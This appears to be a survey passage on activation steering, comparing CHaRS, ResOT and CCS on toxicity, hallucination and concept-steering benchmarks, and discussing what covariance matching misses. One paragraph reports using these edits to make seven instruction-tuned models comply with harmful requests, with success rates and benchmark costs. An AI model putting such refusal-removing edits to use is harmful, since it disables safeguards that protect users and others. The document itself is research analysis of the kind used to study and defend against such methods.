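*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* introduces CHaRS, a method that avoids estimating covariances. It sorts the source and target activations into K clusters each. It then solves a small transport problem between the cluster centres, which determines how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. Source cluster i receives a displacement Dᵢ, from its own centre to the average of the centres it is sent to. The edit is

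x′ = x + α(w₁(x)D₁ + ... + w_K(x)D_K),

where the weights add up to 1 and favour the clusters closest to x. These distances involve every unit, so the edit is not coordinate-wise.

CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances, but moving clusters in different directions can still change the dependence between units. In the first section's table, the hostile pairs form clusters around (1.5, 1.5) and (3.5, 3.5), while the polite pairs form clusters around (1.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 1.5). Matching them in this order gives the displacements (0, 2) and (0, −2). If each pair moves only by its own cluster's displacement, the hostile pairs become (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), and their correlation changes from 0.6 to −1. The correlation on polite text is −0.6, so the edit produces the right sign but too strong a correlation, because the dependence within the clusters also differs. A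 mean shift would have changed nothing, since the hostile and polite pairs have the same mean.

The CHaRS experiments repeated the toxicity test of Linear-AcT on three base models.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 2.93% | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 50.7 |
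| Llama-3-8B, unsteered | 4.80% | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 3.43% | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 73.4 |

CHaRS had higher perplexity and a lower MMLU score than Linear-AcT on all three models, although the paper concludes that CHaRS does not reduce general ability relative to Linear-AcT. CHaRS also removed more toxic text, which can explain its lower MMLU scores on Llama and Qwen, where both methods lost 0.3 to 0.4 MMLU points for each percentage point of toxic text removed. On Gemma, CHaRS lost 1.0 MMLU points per percentage point removed, compared with 0.6 for Linear-AcT. Perplexity also rose more under CHaRS relative to the reduction in toxicity on all three models.

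The results were more favourable when the aim was to make seven instruction-tuned models comply with harmful requests. CHaRS had a success rate 1 to 7 percentage points higher than a plain mean shift. Both edits lowered the average score on five short benchmarks by 5 to 20 points, but their averages were within a point of each other on each model, so CHaRS did almost no extra damage. However, the test set had only 104 requests, so each counts for about one point, and the experimenters seem to have chosen the number of clusters by its success rate on these same requests.

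They also tried giving each unit its own variance within each cluster, on Qwen2.5-7B. With a single cluster, this is the coordinate-wise Gaussian map, and it succeeded on 85.6 per cent of requests, against 91.3 per cent for the mean shift. With five clusters, the figures were 86.5 and 95.2 per cent. The paper suggests that there was too little data to estimate the variances. That is plausible for five clusters, which shared 416 source prompts, but less so for one, because if a unit is Gaussian, 416 values give its variance with a typical error of about 7 per cent. They also estimated the variances from the last token of each prompt but applied the edit to all tokens, which could have lowered the success rate too. The paper reports no benchmark scores for this variant, so it is unclear whether rescaling also did more damage.

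### What do the clusters add to a mean shift?

*One Vector or Many?* re-examines CHaRS and proves that its displacements have a fixed average. If cluster i contains a share pᵢ of the source activations, then

p₁D₁ + ... + p_KD_K = target mean − source mean,

however the transport plan pairs the clusters. The plan moves the whole of every source cluster and fills every target cluster to its own size. The starting points therefore average to the source mean and the end points to the target mean. In the example above, (0, 2) and (0, −2) average to (0, 0), which is the difference between the two means.

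At α = 1, the difference between the CHaRS edit and a mean shift is therefore

(w₁(x) − p₁)D₁ + ... + (w_K(x) − p_K)D_K.

It vanishes if a token's weights equal the cluster sizes, and under the default settings they nearly do. The released code clusters averages over whole texts, but single tokens lie far from all four cluster centres and at almost the same distance from each. Their weights therefore stay close to the cluster sizes, differing by only 1.6 to 2.6 per cent for the median token.

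The steered models behaved as predicted. Eight tests on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B compared CHaRS with a mean shift at every layer (Mean-AcT). In all eight, the two methods were equivalent to within 10 per cent for toxicity and 2 per cent for perplexity. The clusters are therefore unlikely to explain CHaRS's lower MMLU scores.

The same runs suggest that Wikipedia perplexity can understate side effects. At full strength, steering every layer raised perplexity on other harmless human-written text by 24 to 26 per cent in Gemma and 12 per cent in Granite. Published increases for Gemma on Wikipedia text are 1.5 to 7.2 per cent. The difference may arise because Wikipedia text resembles the comments used for fitting, which come from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but the study did not test this explanation.

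#### A version that treats tokens differently

*One Vector or Many?* also tests a version of CHaRS that can differ from the mean shift. This version clusters single tokens into 32 groups and shifts each token mainly by the displacements of its nearest clusters. A control uses the same clusters but adds nearly the same vector to every token. The table compares both with a plain mean shift, with all three applied at one layer and a strength of 3.

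| Measure, relative to the mean shift | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered edit: toxicity at equal strength | −39% | −61% |
| Clustered edit: perplexity at equal toxicity | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant control: toxicity at equal strength | −30% | −29% |
| Nearly constant control: perplexity at equal toxicity | −2.0% | −7.5% |

The comparison at equal toxicity matters most. At equal strength, the clustered edit produced somewhat less fluent text than the mean shift. But the mean shift needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to remove as much toxicity, and at those strengths its text was worse than the clustered edit's. On non-toxic prompts, the clustered edit at a strength of 2 also raised perplexity by less than a mean shift that removed as much toxicity. The difference was 0.15 on Gemma and 0.44 on Granite.

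Treating tokens differently may not be the main reason the clustered edit does better. The control hardly distinguishes between tokens, yet it also left about 30 per cent less toxicity than the mean shift, so some of the gain could come from a better single direction. The size of the gain also depends on the toxicity classifier. With a different one, the clustered edit's advantage in perplexity at a strength of 3 fell to 4.8 per cent on Gemma and 6.4 per cent on Granite.

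The clustered edit did well only when the transport plan was sharp, meaning it sent each cluster to a few nearby ones. A blurred plan sends every cluster towards nearly the same point. In the four-sentence example, it would send both hostile clusters to (2.5, 2.5), leaving only two distinct pairs, (2, 3) and (3, 2). At a strength of 3, text from models steered with a blurred plan collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from about 0.9 to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. The study suggests that the pull towards a common point damaged the text, but did not test this.

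### Gaussian transport in a small subspace

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by matching covariances in a few directions. They gave each model 5,000 images, once with a correct caption and once with a caption that mentions absent objects, and recorded the activations at the last token.

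Their method, ResOT, finds the main directions in the activations for false captions and removes the part that lies within the main directions for correct ones. It edits only along the remaining directions, using the Gaussian transport map with both covariance matrices shrunk by ρ = 0.05. A gate compares how likely the current activation is under the two fitted Gaussians and weakens the edit if the activation already looks like one for a correct caption.

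Zhao and colleagues compared several edits within the same subspace of one model, LLaVA-1.5. BLEU-1 measures how many of a caption's words also appear in human captions. MME is a test of perception and reasoning with a maximum score of 2,800.

| Edit | Captions with absent objects | BLEU-1 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions | 37.8% | 0.190 | 1,785 |
| Mean matching | 32.0% | 0.214 | 1,798 |
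| Mean and covariance matching | 29.2% | 0.227 | 1,814 |
| Mean and covariance matching, with gate | 29.2% | 0.233 | 1,819 |

Without any edit, 51.4 per cent of captions mentioned absent objects. Here, matching covariances strengthened the intended effect without more damage, as both other scores improved. The differences are small, though. The difference of 2.8 percentage points amounts to 14 of 500 captions, and the 16-point difference on MME is less than 1 per cent of the scale. The comparison also lacks an edit that matches only means and variances along the chosen directions, so we cannot tell whether the covariances themselves helped.

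The full ResOT method did little harm on other benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues ran four more on three models, and of the twelve scores, nine rose, one stayed the same and two fell by about 0.2 points. Nullu, which removes directions associated with false descriptions, lowered ten of the twelve scores, by up to 2.8 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covariance matching, because the two methods also edit different directions. GPT-4o rated LLaVA-1.5's descriptions as more accurate with ResOT (6.8 out of 10 instead of 5.7) but slightly less detailed (5.8 instead of 6.1).

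On LLaVA-1.5, all three measures in the table worsened when the edited subspace had more than 32 dimensions. This could be because a larger covariance matrix is harder to estimate, or because a larger subspace contains more information that the model may need. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Using covariances to choose a direction

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use covariances only to find a better steering vector. Their method, CCS, adds a vector with the same direction to every token's activation vector, scaled in proportion to the activation vector's length. It isn't designed to match the dependence between units.

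For each concept c, let S_c be the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over the activations h for that concept, where m is the average of all the concepts' means. This matrix measures how far the activations lie from m in each direction. For the target concept t, CCS computes

A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how strongly the other concepts count. The leading eigenvectors of A are directions in which activations for the target concept lie far from m while those for other concepts stay close to it. CCS keeps only the part of the target's difference from m that lies along these directions.

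To test whether this removes unrelated content, Xenos and colleagues took about 90 per cent of the training examples from a single topic. The unfiltered vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that topic's direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The CCS vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell from about 0.62 to 0.54. The advantage of CCS was therefore much larger on skewed data than on balanced data.

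In their main comparison, Xenos and colleagues measured the strength of each method's effect at roughly the same text quality. For emotions and personality traits, each method's score is the strongest expression it reached while fluency and relevance both stayed above 85 per cent. On Gemma-2-9B, CCS scored 89.4 for emotions, the ordinary difference in means scored 78.9 and Linear-AcT scored 51.6. For personality traits, they scored 82.4, 77.2 and 76.7 respectively.

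These results are consistent with the explanation that side effects come from overlap with other features. They do not isolate that cause, because measuring from the average of all concepts instead of from one neutral set improved steering on its own. The fluency and relevance scores also do not measure whether the model kept its knowledge after an edit.

### What covariance matching still misses

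Two distributions can have the same mean and covariances but very different shapes. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Their two coordinates would have equal variances and zero correlation, as in a round Gaussian cloud. A straight path from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre. The mean and covariances alone would make that part of the path look very typical, even though no day's activation is near it.

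In the manifold steering experiments described earlier, curved paths produced better steered answers than straight ones. The experiments do not show whether curved paths also protect unrelated abilities.

Matching covariances does not match tail dependence either. Suppose the activations of two units follow a Gaussian distribution on source text and a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom on target text, with the same means, variances and correlation of 0.5. The covariance-matching map then changes nothing, although the two units reach their top 1 per cent together more than twice as often on target text.

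The map can even create tail dependence that neither side had. Let two source units be independent, each following a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom scaled to variance 1, and let the target be Gaussian with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The map is

new x₁ = 0.97x₁ + 0.26x₂,

new x₂ = 0.26x₁ + 0.97x₂.

A very large value of either old unit now raises both new ones. The formula for overlapping features gives a coefficient of tail dependence of about 0.04, compared with 0 on both source and target text.

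Real activations can depart from a Gaussian in this way. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the subspace ResOT edits, values along single directions were close to Gaussian in the middle of their range but not in the tails. The joint distribution was more noticeably non-Gaussian.

#### Maps that could match the whole distribution

A triangular map can in principle turn any continuous joint distribution into any other. It first moves unit 1 to its target distribution with the usual one-dimensional map T₁. It then moves unit 2 by

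T₂(x₁, x₂) = Q₂(F₂(x₂ | x₁) | T₁(x₁)).

F₂ gives the rank of x₂ among source activations with the same value of unit 1. Q₂ gives the value with that rank among target activations whose unit 1 equals T₁(x₁). Each later unit depends on all the earlier ones, so the last unit of a Gemma-2-2B layer would need a separate distribution for every combination of values of the other 2,303 units. No dataset would be large enough to estimate these distributions without strong assumptions about their form.

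A triangular map also depends on the order of the units and can move activations further than necessary. To change the correlation between two standard normal units from 0.9 to 0.1, the map leaves x₁ alone and replaces x₂ with 2.28x₂ − 1.95x₁. The average squared movement is 0.95, compared with 0.51 for the optimal map.

A copula-based map could adjust the units' ranks together and then give each unit its target marginal distribution. With a Gaussian copula, the map would need about as many parameters as covariance matching and still could not produce tail dependence. A t copula can produce it, but uses the same degrees-of-freedom parameter for the tails of every pair of units. Normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks, are more flexible. One flow could turn source activations into Gaussian noise, and a second could turn that noise into target activations. Both flows would have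 to learn the tails from the few examples that reach them, and it is unclear whether this edit would damage other abilities less than a mean shift does.

Even matching the joint distribution would not be enough to preserve other abilities, because an edit also has to keep whatever distinguishes one text from another. For example, replacing every activation vector with one from a randomly chosen polite text would reproduce the polite distribution perfectly, but the model would lose the content of the text it was reading.
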